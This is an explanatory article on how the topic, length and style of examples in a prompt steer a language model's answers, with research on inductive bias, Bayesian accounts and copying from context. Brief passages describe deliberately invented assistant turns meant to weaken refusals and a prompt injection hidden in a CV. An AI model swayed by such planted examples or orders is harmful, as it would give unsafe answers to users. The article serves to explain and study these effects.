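# How the Topic and Style of Examples in a Prompt Steer a Language Model's Answers

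## How a language model learns from examples in its prompt

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that continues text by computing what is likely to come next. People often put a few worked examples before their question in the prompt, the text a model receives as input, because the model then tends to answer in the same manner. Researchers call this in-context learning, a change in a model's behaviour in response to material in its prompt, with no change to the model itself. Besides showing the task, an example has a subject, a length, a layout and a tone, and the model can carry any of these into its answer. This is usually harmless, but it matters which of these features the model has picked up when an incomplete or reckless answer could injure someone.

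### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, defines tokens as atomic units such as a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, usually one of the more probable, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model's context is all the text it processes before a given step, including instructions, examples, documents, earlier turns of a conversation and any part of the answer already generated.

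*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a short example of how much context matters. The prompt contains two finished sentences, "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*) assigns the highest probability to "Polish", although the prompt contains no instruction to give a nationality. Without the first two sentences, "born" or "a" would continue the third just as naturally.

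The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. This product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. An answer of twenty tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in a million. Researchers therefore often use the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. A token with a probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, and less likely tokens have negative values. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 becomes about −0.7 and a probability of 0.01 about −4.6. A difference between two log-probabilities corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so a token whose log-probability is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable.

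Early text influences later text through attention heads. An attention head is a small component of the network that, at each position, assigns weights to the earlier tokens and carries information forward mostly from those with the highest weights. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads in each, so the wording of an example can influence a token hundreds of positions later through many different heads.

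### Examples in place of training

Brown and colleagues contrast in-context learning with the older method, fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers (175 billion in GPT-3) that determine how it turns a context into probabilities. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. The examples go into the prompt as demonstrations, each usually a question with its answer, followed by the query, the question the model has to answer. A prompt without demonstrations is "zero-shot", a prompt with one is "one-shot" and a prompt with several is "few-shot". For GPT-3, few-shot typically meant 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted into a context of 2,048 tokens.

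On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. One solved trivia question rarely contains the answer to another, so the demonstrations probably helped mostly in some other way, perhaps by showing the kind of answer that the test accepts. Consistent with this, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) later found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that replacing the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones barely reduced performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, across 12 models.

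Demonstrations in the prompt don't change the model's weights, so their effect disappears once they are removed from the context. It is less clear whether this effect should be called "learning". Brown and colleagues left open whether a model acquires a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training. Xie and colleagues lean towards recognition. In their account, the model infers a latent concept, which is an unstated task or topic that would explain the examples.

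Newer models need demonstrations less. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that models such as ChatGPT handle questions and instructions fairly robustly without them. Developers still use demonstrations to control the form of an answer. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, ranks them among the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure.

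### A conversation as one text

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens, although the chat window shows separate messages from different people. According to *Chat templates*, a guide by the open-model distributor Hugging Face, software joins the messages and inserts control tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The last marker opens the assistant's turn. If a programmer leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

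This sequence can contain much besides the user's words. It usually starts with a system prompt, which is a block of standing instructions. An attached document can enter as more text. When the model calls a tool, which is a program such as a web search, the software appends the result to the conversation as a new message and runs the model again. OpenAI explains that developers can also send "assistant" messages that the model never generated, which lets them present demonstrations as earlier turns of the same chat. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject a request that ends in a half-written assistant message, but they still accept assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation. The model's own answers also stay in the context and can work as examples for its later ones.

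OpenAI ranks these sources by authority. System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages, while assistant messages, tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. OpenAI wants its models to follow this ranking but has to train them to do so, because the basic computation does not enforce it. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no separate internal channels for data and instructions, "only ever 'next token'".

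The label in front of a statement can still have a large effect on whether a model follows it. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, added to each of 500 multiple-choice questions a statement that a particular wrong option was the answer, and varied only the label before it. GPT-5.5 chose that wrong option 95.6% of the time after the label "Instruction", 72.4% with no label and 11.4% after "Example". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller open model, they measured log-probabilities just before the answer. With "Instruction", the wrong option's log-probability was on average 9.2 higher than the correct option's, a ratio of roughly 10,000 to 1 if the logarithms are natural. With "Example", the correct option's was 5.7 higher, or about 300 to 1.

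So a model can treat text marked as an example quite differently from text marked as an order. This is only partly reassuring, because the planted statement was a claim with no worked demonstration to imitate, and the experiment measured whether the model adopted its content. A model could ignore an example's claims and still copy its length or tone.

### Training a model to assist and to refuse

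Training usually begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. The resulting base model will continue a medical question in any way that such text might, including with another question. Developers then use instruction training, which fine-tunes the model on conversations so that a helpful reply becomes the probable continuation of a request.

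Safety training adjusts the same weights to change how the model responds to dangerous requests. Developers may train the model on sample conversations that show the behavior they want, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring process rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Either way, the training can change behavior in situations very different from the examples. Anthropic reports on its alignment blog that it trained Claude on a small set of chats in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas. Misaligned behavior then fell to zero in a test where the model faced such dilemmas itself while using tools.

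The resulting assistant answers most requests and refuses some. OpenAI tells its models to follow users' and developers' instructions except in certain categories, where they should refuse or give a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as it safely can. Answering a request instead of refusing it is called compliance, or harmful compliance if the model was trained to refuse that request.

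A refusal is a sequence of tokens, like any other output. Safety training makes refusals probable after certain requests, but the rest of the context, including any examples, also affects that probability. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training cannot cover every context, and that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Monitoring and policy enforcement around the model provide further protection, so a weakened refusal does not always mean that harmful text reaches a user.

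### Six trivia questions and a question about medicines

Suppose a developer runs a quiz service and wants short answers. The prompt contains six trivia questions, each with a one-line answer. One question is whether the moon or the sun is bigger, and the answer is "The sun." Another is whether a virus or a bacterium is bigger, and the answer is "A bacterium." Then a user names two medicines and asks whether it is safe to take them together, which the developer never planned for.

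This is a reasonable question, and refusing to answer it would help nobody. A good answer depends on the doses, the person's other illnesses and what else they take, and it mentions the symptoms that mean they should see a doctor. What might the model carry over from the six examples?

The model might carry over only the task of answering a factual question correctly, as the developer intended. Or it might carry over the topic and treat the medicines as one more piece of general knowledge. It could also copy the brevity of the examples. A model ends its message by generating a marker, which has a probability like any other token. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after one short sentence about the medicines the marker has a probability of 5% in a fresh chat and 60% after six one-line answers. A warning that would have come in the second sentence then has at most a 40% chance of appearing,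 down from as much as 95%. The layout matters too, because a bare phrase has no obvious place for a condition or an exception.

The last candidate is a rule about what to answer. All six questions received an immediate, confident reply, with no question in return, expression of doubt or refusal. A model that generalised from this might answer the next query the same way, without asking about the dose. If the query were a dangerous request, a model following the same rule would tend to comply.

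The examples fit all of these readings equally well because they are short, are about trivia and contain no hesitation. One reply about the medicines would seldom reveal which of these features influenced it. To find out, an experimenter has to change one feature while keeping the others the same.

A model can pick up features of even a good example that the example's author did not mean to teach. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* asks a model to list a phone's specifications as named data fields, then adds one example about a wireless router to get the field names in lower case. The new answer has lower-case names, but it also has a "product" field, which was in the router example and not in the first answer. This extra field is harmless, but the guide warns that without clear instructions a model may pick up unintended patterns, and that too many examples can make it fit its answer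 too closely to them. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering* cautions that recent models, including Claude 4.x, attend closely to the details of the examples they receive. Both vendors give this advice without measurements, but it offers little reason to expect that more capable models will stop picking up incidental features.

Some of the carry-over is intended. OpenAI wants tone and style to shift with cues in the context, but truthfulness and objectivity to change only on an explicit instruction. The quiz developer should therefore get short answers, but they must still be true. This distinction is harder to apply to a one-line reply about the medicines, because every word can be correct while the reply leaves out the condition under which the combination is dangerous.

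### Vulnerability, accidental and deliberate

From here on, "vulnerability" means that the same ability that makes examples useful also lets their irrelevant or harmful features affect the answer. In computer security, the word usually refers to a flaw that engineers can fix without changing what the program is for. A fix is harder to define here, because a model that ignored the length of its examples would be safer in the medicines case but useless to the quiz developer. The influence of examples is a failure only when one of their features makes the answer less accurate or less safe.

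The quiz prompt influences the model accidentally, because the developer chose the examples for a harmless purpose without thinking about medical questions. Influence is deliberate when someone selects or writes examples to change how the model treats a query, for instance by inventing earlier turns in which an assistant complies with requests it should refuse. The two differ in the person's purpose, which the model can at most infer from the text. Identical tokens produce identical probabilities, whatever the reason for including them. Prompt injection, David C's subject, overlaps with deliberate influence, but its standard form is an order hidden in a document, such as a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate. Examples can influence the model without giving an order.

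Deliberate and accidental influence require different evidence. Someone who wants to weaken a refusal can try many sets of examples and keep the ones that work, so a high success rate in such a trial shows that examples can weaken refusals, but not how often ordinary prompts go wrong. The quiz developer writes one prompt, tests it on trivia, and may never find out how it affected the model's answer to the question about the medicines.

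## Which features of the examples a model generalises

Suppose a prompt contains sixteen short reviews, each followed by a 1 or a 0. Every review with a 1 praises a film, and every review with a 0 complains about a restaurant, so either sentiment or topic could explain the labels. The query is a review that praises a restaurant. If the model has generalised from sentiment, it will answer 1, and if it has generalised from topic, it will answer 0.

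Researchers call such examples underspecified demonstrations because more than one rule accounts for all the labels. The six trivia questions in the quiz prompt are also underspecified, and they fit more than two rules. Writing better examples only partly solves this, since any short list will share some features by chance. The model's response to a new query therefore depends partly on its inductive bias, its tendency to use some features rather than others when the examples fit more than one rule.

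### Sentiment against topic, length and punctuation

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) ran an early systematic test of this bias in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They used four tasks: judging the sentiment of reviews, spotting toxic comments, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. For each task they paired the feature the labels normally track, such as sentiment, with an alternative, such as topic, length or the final punctuation mark. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, eight for each label, and the two features pointed to the same label in all of them. The features pointed to different labels in the 1,200 test examples, so each answer showed which feature the model had used. A score of 50% for a feature means the model had no preference.

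The researchers tested two versions of GPT-3: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which had also gone through instruction training. On reviews, both generally had a strong bias towards sentiment over the alternatives. On toxic comments, neither had a clear bias. The models differed on tasks with pairs of texts, where davinci tended to use shallow features, such as whether the texts shared words, and text-davinci-002 used the meaning. Because the same demonstrations led two closely related models to different rules, a developer who tests a prompt on one model can't assume that another will generalise from it in the same way.

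Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards a chosen feature. They replaced 0 and 1 with words related to the feature, added an instruction, added a short explanation to every demonstration, or replaced half of the demonstrations with ones in which only the chosen feature predicted the label. The first row below gives the share of answers that matched the chosen feature before any of these interventions. The other rows give the change in that share after each intervention, in percentage points, averaged over features and datasets. The columns for the usual feature leave out the reviews, where the models already strongly favoured sentiment.

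| Change to the prompt | Usual feature, davinci | Usual feature, text-davinci-002 | Alternative feature, davinci | Alternative feature, text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Half the demonstrations swapped | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

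Instructions had almost no effect on the base model but worked well on the instruction-trained one. In the last row, eight of the 16 demonstrations contradicted the usual rule, yet text-davinci-002 still followed the alternative only about 52% of the time. Explaining the alternative rule worked better than including examples that supported it.

The averages also hide large differences between features. Meaningful label words raised text-davinci-002's use of genre (government documents or fiction) from 28.7% to 95.5% when genre was the alternative feature, but lowered its use of length from 27.3% to 22.8% when length was the alternative. Features unrelated to meaning, such as length and shared words, were hard to impose on either model. This is mildly reassuring for the quiz developer, who does not want the model to treat length as the point of the examples, but in these tests length meant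 the length of the input, and the answer was always a single label.

Both models are now very old, but later work has found similar preferences with other kinds of material. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on invented categories. For instance, the models were shown a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", and then asked about a yellow cube. On average they favoured shape over colour. When the examples were in words, they leaned towards whichever feature the description mentioned first, although the strength and even the direction of these effects varied between models and tasks. Allen and colleagues suggest that people tend to mention what matters first, and that the models may have learned this habit from their training text. If so, a prompt's author can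 change the rule a model infers just by reordering the adjectives in an example.

Adding more examples does not necessarily help if the new ones are as ambiguous as the old. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares prompts with two, four or eight demonstrations, drawn either from an ambiguous pool or from a pool that fits only one rule. Accuracy was higher with the second pool, and the gap generally widened with more demonstrations.

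Correctly labelled examples can also teach a model an unwanted feature. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited film reviews to reverse their sentiment, for example by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and updated the labels to match. Llama-2-7B classified 96.4% of ordinary reviews correctly with 32 unedited demonstrations, but only 56.9% with 32 edited ones, although every prompt included an instruction to do sentiment analysis. Replacing the demonstrations with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, reduced accuracy only mildly, so failure to recognise the task probably does not explain the drop. Qiu and colleagues think the model instead learned the reversal of sentiment as part of the rule and applied it to reviews that contained no reversal.

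Llama-3.1-8B fell from 98.2% to 66.0%, while the edits had almost no effect on the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 models. Larger, more recent models seem better at ignoring this particular feature. The result may not hold for features such as tone and brevity, which developers often want a model to copy.

### Length as a cue to a label

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, studied the effect of length more closely. They used seven datasets with two labels each, taking the demonstrations for one label from its shortest inputs and those for the other from its longest. A standard prompt contained 16 demonstrations. They compared the accuracy of five open models, with 2.7 to 8 billion weights, on short and long test inputs. Accuracy fell on inputs whose length was unlike that of the demonstrations with the same label. For instance, a model was worse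 at recognising a long paraphrase if all the example paraphrases were short.

With prompts of 2 to 32 demonstrations, the bias generally appeared once there were about eight, and then tended to grow. On one dataset, a difference of roughly three tokens between the average lengths of the examples for the two labels was enough to produce the bias. Within one family of models, from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the bias did not vary consistently with model size.

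Length had only a weak influence in the earlier GPT-3 tests, perhaps because the task was easier. The sentiment of a film review is easy to detect, whereas the two datasets that Schoch and Ji describe in most detail are hard by design. The meaning of the text may therefore have been less helpful to the fairly small models they tested.

Schoch and Ji tested whether a model uses the length of an input to predict its label. Their results show that a model can pick up an incidental statistical pattern from a handful of examples. They did not test whether short example answers make new answers shorter, which would need different experiments.

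### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie and colleagues use pre-training to explain why a model favours one rule over another that fits the examples equally well. A document usually keeps to one subject and one kind of writing, so a model can predict the later sentences better if it infers the kind of document from the earlier ones. In their simplified version of pre-training, each document comes from a latent concept, which fixes the probabilities of all the text in that document. A prompt made of examples is an unusual document, since a biography would rarely go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", but the examples still carry evidence about the concept they share.

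The model's probability for an answer is then a weighted average over all the concepts c:

P(answer | examples, query) = Σ<sub>c</sub> P(answer | c, query) × P(c | examples, query)

The first factor is the probability of the answer if c were the right concept. The second, the probability of c given the prompt, is the weight. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to the prior probability of c multiplied by its likelihood, which is the probability that c assigns to the examples and the query. The prior reflects how common the concept was in training. The account only requires the model's outputs to match the result of this calculation, so the model doesn't have to store a list of concepts or carry out the multiplication.

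Two rules that fit the examples equally well have the same likelihood and differ only in their priors. This would explain why GPT-3 generalised sentiment rather than topic, provided that labelling reviews by sentiment was much more common in its training data than labelling by topic. It would also explain why eight contrary demonstrations did not always overturn a strong preference.

Xie and colleagues proved that such a predictor reaches the lowest possible error as the number of examples grows without limit. This holds if the concept behind the prompt differs from other concepts by enough to outweigh the mismatch between the prompt and the training data. When concepts are too similar to meet this condition, the error still falls as each example gets longer, so the text of the inputs carries information as well as the labels. The proof concerns an idealised kind of training data, and the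 experiments used small models trained on synthetic documents, so the evidence about commercial chat models is fairly indirect.

### Two concepts for the quiz prompt

The quiz prompt can serve as a worked case, with invented numbers. Suppose only two concepts are available, a terse quiz-answerer with a prior of 0.1 and a careful adviser with a prior of 0.9. The quiz-answerer gives a one-line answer with probability 0.9 and the adviser with probability 0.3, so each one-line example multiplies the odds in favour of the quiz-answerer by 0.9/0.3, or 3. The odds start at 1 to 9 and become even after two examples, 9 to 1 after four, and 81 to 1 after six.

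Suppose the adviser would include a necessary warning about the medicines 90% of the time and the quiz-answerer 10% of the time. Without examples, the formula gives the warning a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This falls to 0.50 after two examples, 0.18 after four and 0.11 after six. The probability falls fastest when the adviser and the quiz-answerer are about equally likely, so the second and third examples each lower it more than the first does.

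This calculation leaves out the query, which is also evidence. Few quizzes ask whether someone can safely take two medicines together, so the question should shift the odds back towards the adviser. The trivia examples are also weaker evidence than the calculation implies. A careful adviser would probably answer "The sun" too, because comparing the sizes of the sun and the moon requires no caveat. If the adviser's likelihood for such examples is close to 0.9, they barely change the odds.

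Brevity and care are separate features, and a good pharmacist can be both brief and careful. Suppose that 10% of the answerers in the training text are brief, that 90% are careful, and that the two traits are unrelated. If a brief answerer is three times as likely as other answerers to write each one-line example in the prompt, four such examples raise the probability that the answerer is brief from 0.1 to 0.9. The probability that the answerer is careful stays at 0.9, because brief answerers are careful just as often as the others.

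The result changes if brevity and carelessness tend to occur together. If only 40% of brief answerers are careful, while 90% of all answerers still are, the same four examples lower the probability of care to about 0.46, even though none of them contains anything careless. On this account, the danger in the quiz prompt depends on how closely brevity and carelessness were associated in the model's training, which can't be determined from the theory alone. The theory also doesn't address the simpler problem that a model that has inferred a brief and careful answerer may still answer too briefly to include the warning.

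### How well the Bayesian account fits real models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined the account with activation steering. In this technique, researchers add a fixed vector to the numbers that a model computes in one of its layers, and so push its behaviour in a chosen direction. They proposed that examples supply evidence for a concept while steering changes its prior. In logarithms, the two effects simply add up:

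log odds of the concept = b + a·m + γ·N<sup>1−α</sup>

Here N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the steering, b represents the prior odds, and a, γ and α are constants that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to the model's behaviour. In the main tests, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 yes-or-no answers from someone with a particular outlook, such as narcissism or moral nihilism. As the number of examples increased, the probability that the model answered in character rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. Steering towards the trait shifted this S-shaped curve so that fewer examples were needed, and steering away from it did the opposite. Across five datasets, the formula's predictions for held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

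The exponent 1−α reflects that evidence from real examples grew more slowly than their number, so the tenth example added less than the first. If α were 0.5 in the worked case, the quiz-answerer would need four examples instead of two to reach even odds, and 16 instead of four to reach nine to one.

The correlation of 0.98 is impressive, though somewhat less so than it looks, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages and the held-out data came from other steering strengths on the same smooth curves. Each test also involved only a single trait and its absence, so the experiments don't address the objection about brevity and care. To test that objection, a researcher would have to show the model examples of one trait and measure the other.

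A simpler test uses coin flips, for which the correct Bayesian answer is easy to calculate. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested started with a bias towards heads. Models without instruction training generally gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different figure. Showing the models flips worked better than stating the odds. Three flips improved the estimates noticeably, although even 100 did not fully correct Llama-3.1-8B. When the probability of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through a sequence, the estimates fitted a Bayesian calculation that gradually discounts older flips better than the ordinary one, which counts all flips equally.

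This discounting already departs from the simple account. If examples are independent pieces of evidence, multiplying their likelihoods gives the same result in any order. Yet reordering them can change a model's predictions, and *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) concludes that present models cannot be exact Bayesian predictors in this sense, though they could still be close to one on average. Order matters in practice for some models. When Qiu and colleagues replaced 28 of the 32 reviews with edited ones, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% with the edited reviews nearest the query and 72.9% with them in random positions.

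Other tests also provide evidence against the strict version. Falck and colleagues (2024) reported that models' predictions drift in ways that a coherent Bayesian predictor's would not. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same drift when Llama-3.1-8B answered a commonsense question repeatedly, but the drift mostly stopped after about five answers. That experiment used the model's own answers, so it is only loosely relevant to demonstrations written by someone else. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested a wider range of problems and found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in the prompt.

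*BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) separates two steps that the formula combines. Seven models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, had to infer a hidden quantity from evidence that arrived over several turns, then use it to predict an outcome. Larger models were better at the inference and occasionally matched the exact Bayesian result, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Similarly, a model might infer that the quiz developer wants careful answers and still fail to give them.

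The account therefore works best as an approximation. It describes fairly well how a model's average behaviour shifts as examples accumulate, at least for a single trait, and explains why some features need more examples than others. It is much less reliable for predicting an individual answer.

### Whether the labels matter

The same account helps explain an older dispute about what demonstrations contribute. In 2022, Min and colleagues found that random labels barely reduced performance, and argued that demonstrations work mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which labels are available and how to lay out the answer. Yoo and colleagues replied that year that pairing inputs with the correct labels does matter under some conditions. Both findings are plausible in Bayesian terms. A few film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" are strong evidence that the task is sentiment analysis,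 even if some labels are wrong, but enough consistently wrong labels should favour another rule.

Random labels are a mild test, because with two options about half of them will be correct by chance. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) systematically reversed the labels instead, and correct labels clearly mattered in this comparison. Across eight tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5% accuracy with no examples, 79.3% with eight correct ones and 52.8% with eight reversed ones. On one set of film reviews, its accuracy fell from 90.4% without examples to 47.4% with reversed ones, so it followed the reversed rule about half the time.

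Krishna Kumar also concludes that models of up to 12 billion weights cannot learn reversed labels from a prompt. This is harder to accept, because on sentiment tasks one reversed example lowered scores by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered them by more than 40, and the trend might well have continued with more examples. Other results are mixed. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models tested, including two with only about 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights, learned reversed labels on tasks about the content of a given text. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models that relied on examples alone did very poorly with reversed yes-or-no answers, and fine-tuned models did much better.

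The subject matter of the inputs can also have a large effect. Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, chose examples that covered the topics each query required. On a set of science questions, Llama-3.2-1B scored 64.1% with no examples, 64.9% with random ones and 74.6% with the chosen ones. The random examples hardly helped, even though they came from the same collection and had the right format and kind of answer. Llama-3.1-8B improved less, from 92.0% with random examples to 95.2% with chosen ones. The chosen examples may have helped by containing relevant facts, so the gains don't prove that the models inferred a topic.

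The set of labels in the examples can matter more than whether each label is correct. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six base models eight demonstrations, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was 12% or lower in every model, compared with 51% to 86% when the demonstrations had a balanced mix of labels. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42% with seven "cat" labels out of eight and zero with all eight. When Liu used a mix of five nonsense labels, such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

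Liu considers this inconsistent with the Bayesian account because varied nonsense should carry no information. That seems wrong, because eight nonsense labels in a row are good evidence for a task whose answers are nonsense words. The result fits the Bayesian account about as well as it fits the simpler explanation that the model copies words from the prompt, and behaviour alone may not distinguish the two. Measurements inside Llama-3.2-1B are more informative. With eight "cat" labels in the prompt, the middle layers still favoured "dog" almost every time, and the later layers then overrode that preference.

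## Repeating words and sentences from the prompt

Liu's nonsense labels left open whether the models had inferred a task or simply favoured words already in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, studied the second possibility with prompts that left almost nothing to infer. Given only "Greece is located on the continent of", Llama-3.1-8B confidently answered "Europe". Adding "Japan is in Asia" or just the word "Asia" in front made "Asia" more probable. The researchers called this effect contextual entrainment, meaning that words or sentences become more probable because they appeared earlier in the prompt, whether or not they are relevant.

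### Four kinds of context

Niu and colleagues took 15 kinds of fact, such as capitals, currencies and the colours of fruit, from a public dataset. They put a short context before each question and compared the model's output with and without it. They tracked the correct answer and the planted word, the word in the context that could be mistaken for an answer. For the question "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", the correct answer was "orange". The table shows average probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B with three of the contexts.

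| Context | Example | Planted word, without and with the context | Correct answer, without and with the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | "On the inside, bananas are white." | 0.5% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random | "Promotion" | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

A planted word typically started with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and its appearance in the prompt could raise that 10- to 100-fold. The effect appeared in all five models tested, from the old GPT-2 XL to Llama-2-13B. Instruction training did not remove it, and in the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of a random word from the prompt rose about 100-fold.

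The last kind of context is counterfactual, such as "On the inside, bananas are green." False statements raised the probability of the words they introduced more than true statements did. Entrainment therefore depends partly on meaning, although it can also occur with random, unrelated words.

### Why the answer usually stays the same

A very unlikely word can become a hundred times more probable and still be very unlikely. On questions about capital cities, the capital planted in the prompt rose from an average of 1,757th to about 38th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, while the correct capital stayed first. Software that always picks the most probable token would still have answered with the correct capital. If the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, a word that rises from 0.008% to 0.25% goes from appearing about once in 12,000 answers to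 about once in 400.

Whether a related sentence changes the answer depends largely on how far ahead the correct answer was to begin with. Niu and colleagues measured this lead in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Differences between logits can be converted into odds. When the question was about a country's largest city, the correct answer's average lead corresponded to odds of about 46,000 to 1. A related sentence cut this to 5,000 to 1, which would hardly ever change the answer. For the colour of a fruit's inside, the odds fell from about 11 to 1 to less than 3 to 1, which would change the answer quite often.

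The same reasoning applies to the quiz prompt. "Bacterium" is hardly a possible reply to a question about whether two medicines are safe together, so making it 30 times more probable would not change the answer. But if one of the trivia answers had been a possible reply, such as "Yes", and the model were nearly undecided, a small increase in that word's probability could make it the first word of the answer. The model would then probably write the rest of the answer to fit. Niu and colleagues did not test questions of this kind, so this is an extrapolation.

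### An irrelevant example that helps

Entrainment is not always harmful, because the context that causes it can also make the correct answer more probable. When Niu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the words "In Argentina, people speak the language of", its top continuations included "love" and "football". These finish the sentence reasonably, but they are not the kind of answer the researchers wanted. When the researchers added the sentence "In Russia, the primary language is Russian", the top continuations included "Spanish", "Spain" and the first part of "Castilian".

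The sentence about Russia makes clear that the question is about languages in the literal sense, but a filter that removes irrelevant text might well delete it because it doesn't mention Argentina. Across the questions about national languages, related sentences raised the average probability of the correct answer from 23% to 56%. Unrelated facts raised it just as much, whereas a single random word lowered it slightly. Any plain statement of fact seems to have been enough to suggest that the answer should also be a fact.

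### Induction heads and repeated prefixes

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) had already described a more specific kind of copying, in which attention heads continue a sequence the way it continued before. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", these induction heads make "sat on the mat" more likely to come next. In the usual notation, they complete [A][B] … [A] with [B].

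In small models, this takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" came just before it. When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head attends mostly to the position with that record and raises the logit of "sat". Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by this behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, so the heads do not depend on familiar phrases.

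An induction head needs a repeated prefix, the [A] in the notation, but entrainment does not. The word "Promotion" became more probable after a question about mangoes even though nothing in the question repeated the text before it. Random words show this difference most clearly. Niu and colleagues' related contexts are less clear evidence because "bananas are white" and "They are" share "are", which could also trigger an induction head.

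Both kinds of copying could affect the quiz prompt. Each example answer ends with a full stop, followed by the marker that ends the message. An induction head that matched the full stop would make this marker more likely after the first sentence about the medicines. Short examples could produce a short answer this way, although none of these experiments tested it.

Induction heads also seem important for useful learning from examples. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and found that switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but they had only correlational evidence for large models. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, later reported that switching off 1% of these heads substantially reduced a model's ability to learn from a few examples and had a smaller effect on its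 performance without examples.

A model can copy the meaning of text in its prompt without copying the exact words. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, separated attention heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy the meaning of whole words. When they switched off 32 of the token-copying heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Switching off the meaning-copying heads instead made the model worse at translating and matching synonyms, but left exact copying intact. A developer who searches answers for phrases lifted from the examples could therefore miss paraphrased copying, as well as the looser influence of a theme.

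### Repetition strengthens the effect

Several examples with the same wording have a much larger effect than one. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in a prompt for LLaMA-7B. The probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They also repeated pairs of tokens while changing the other tokens. When the two tokens were next to each other, a few repetitions raised the probability of the later one from about 0 to 0.4. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, and the number of tokens in between made little difference.

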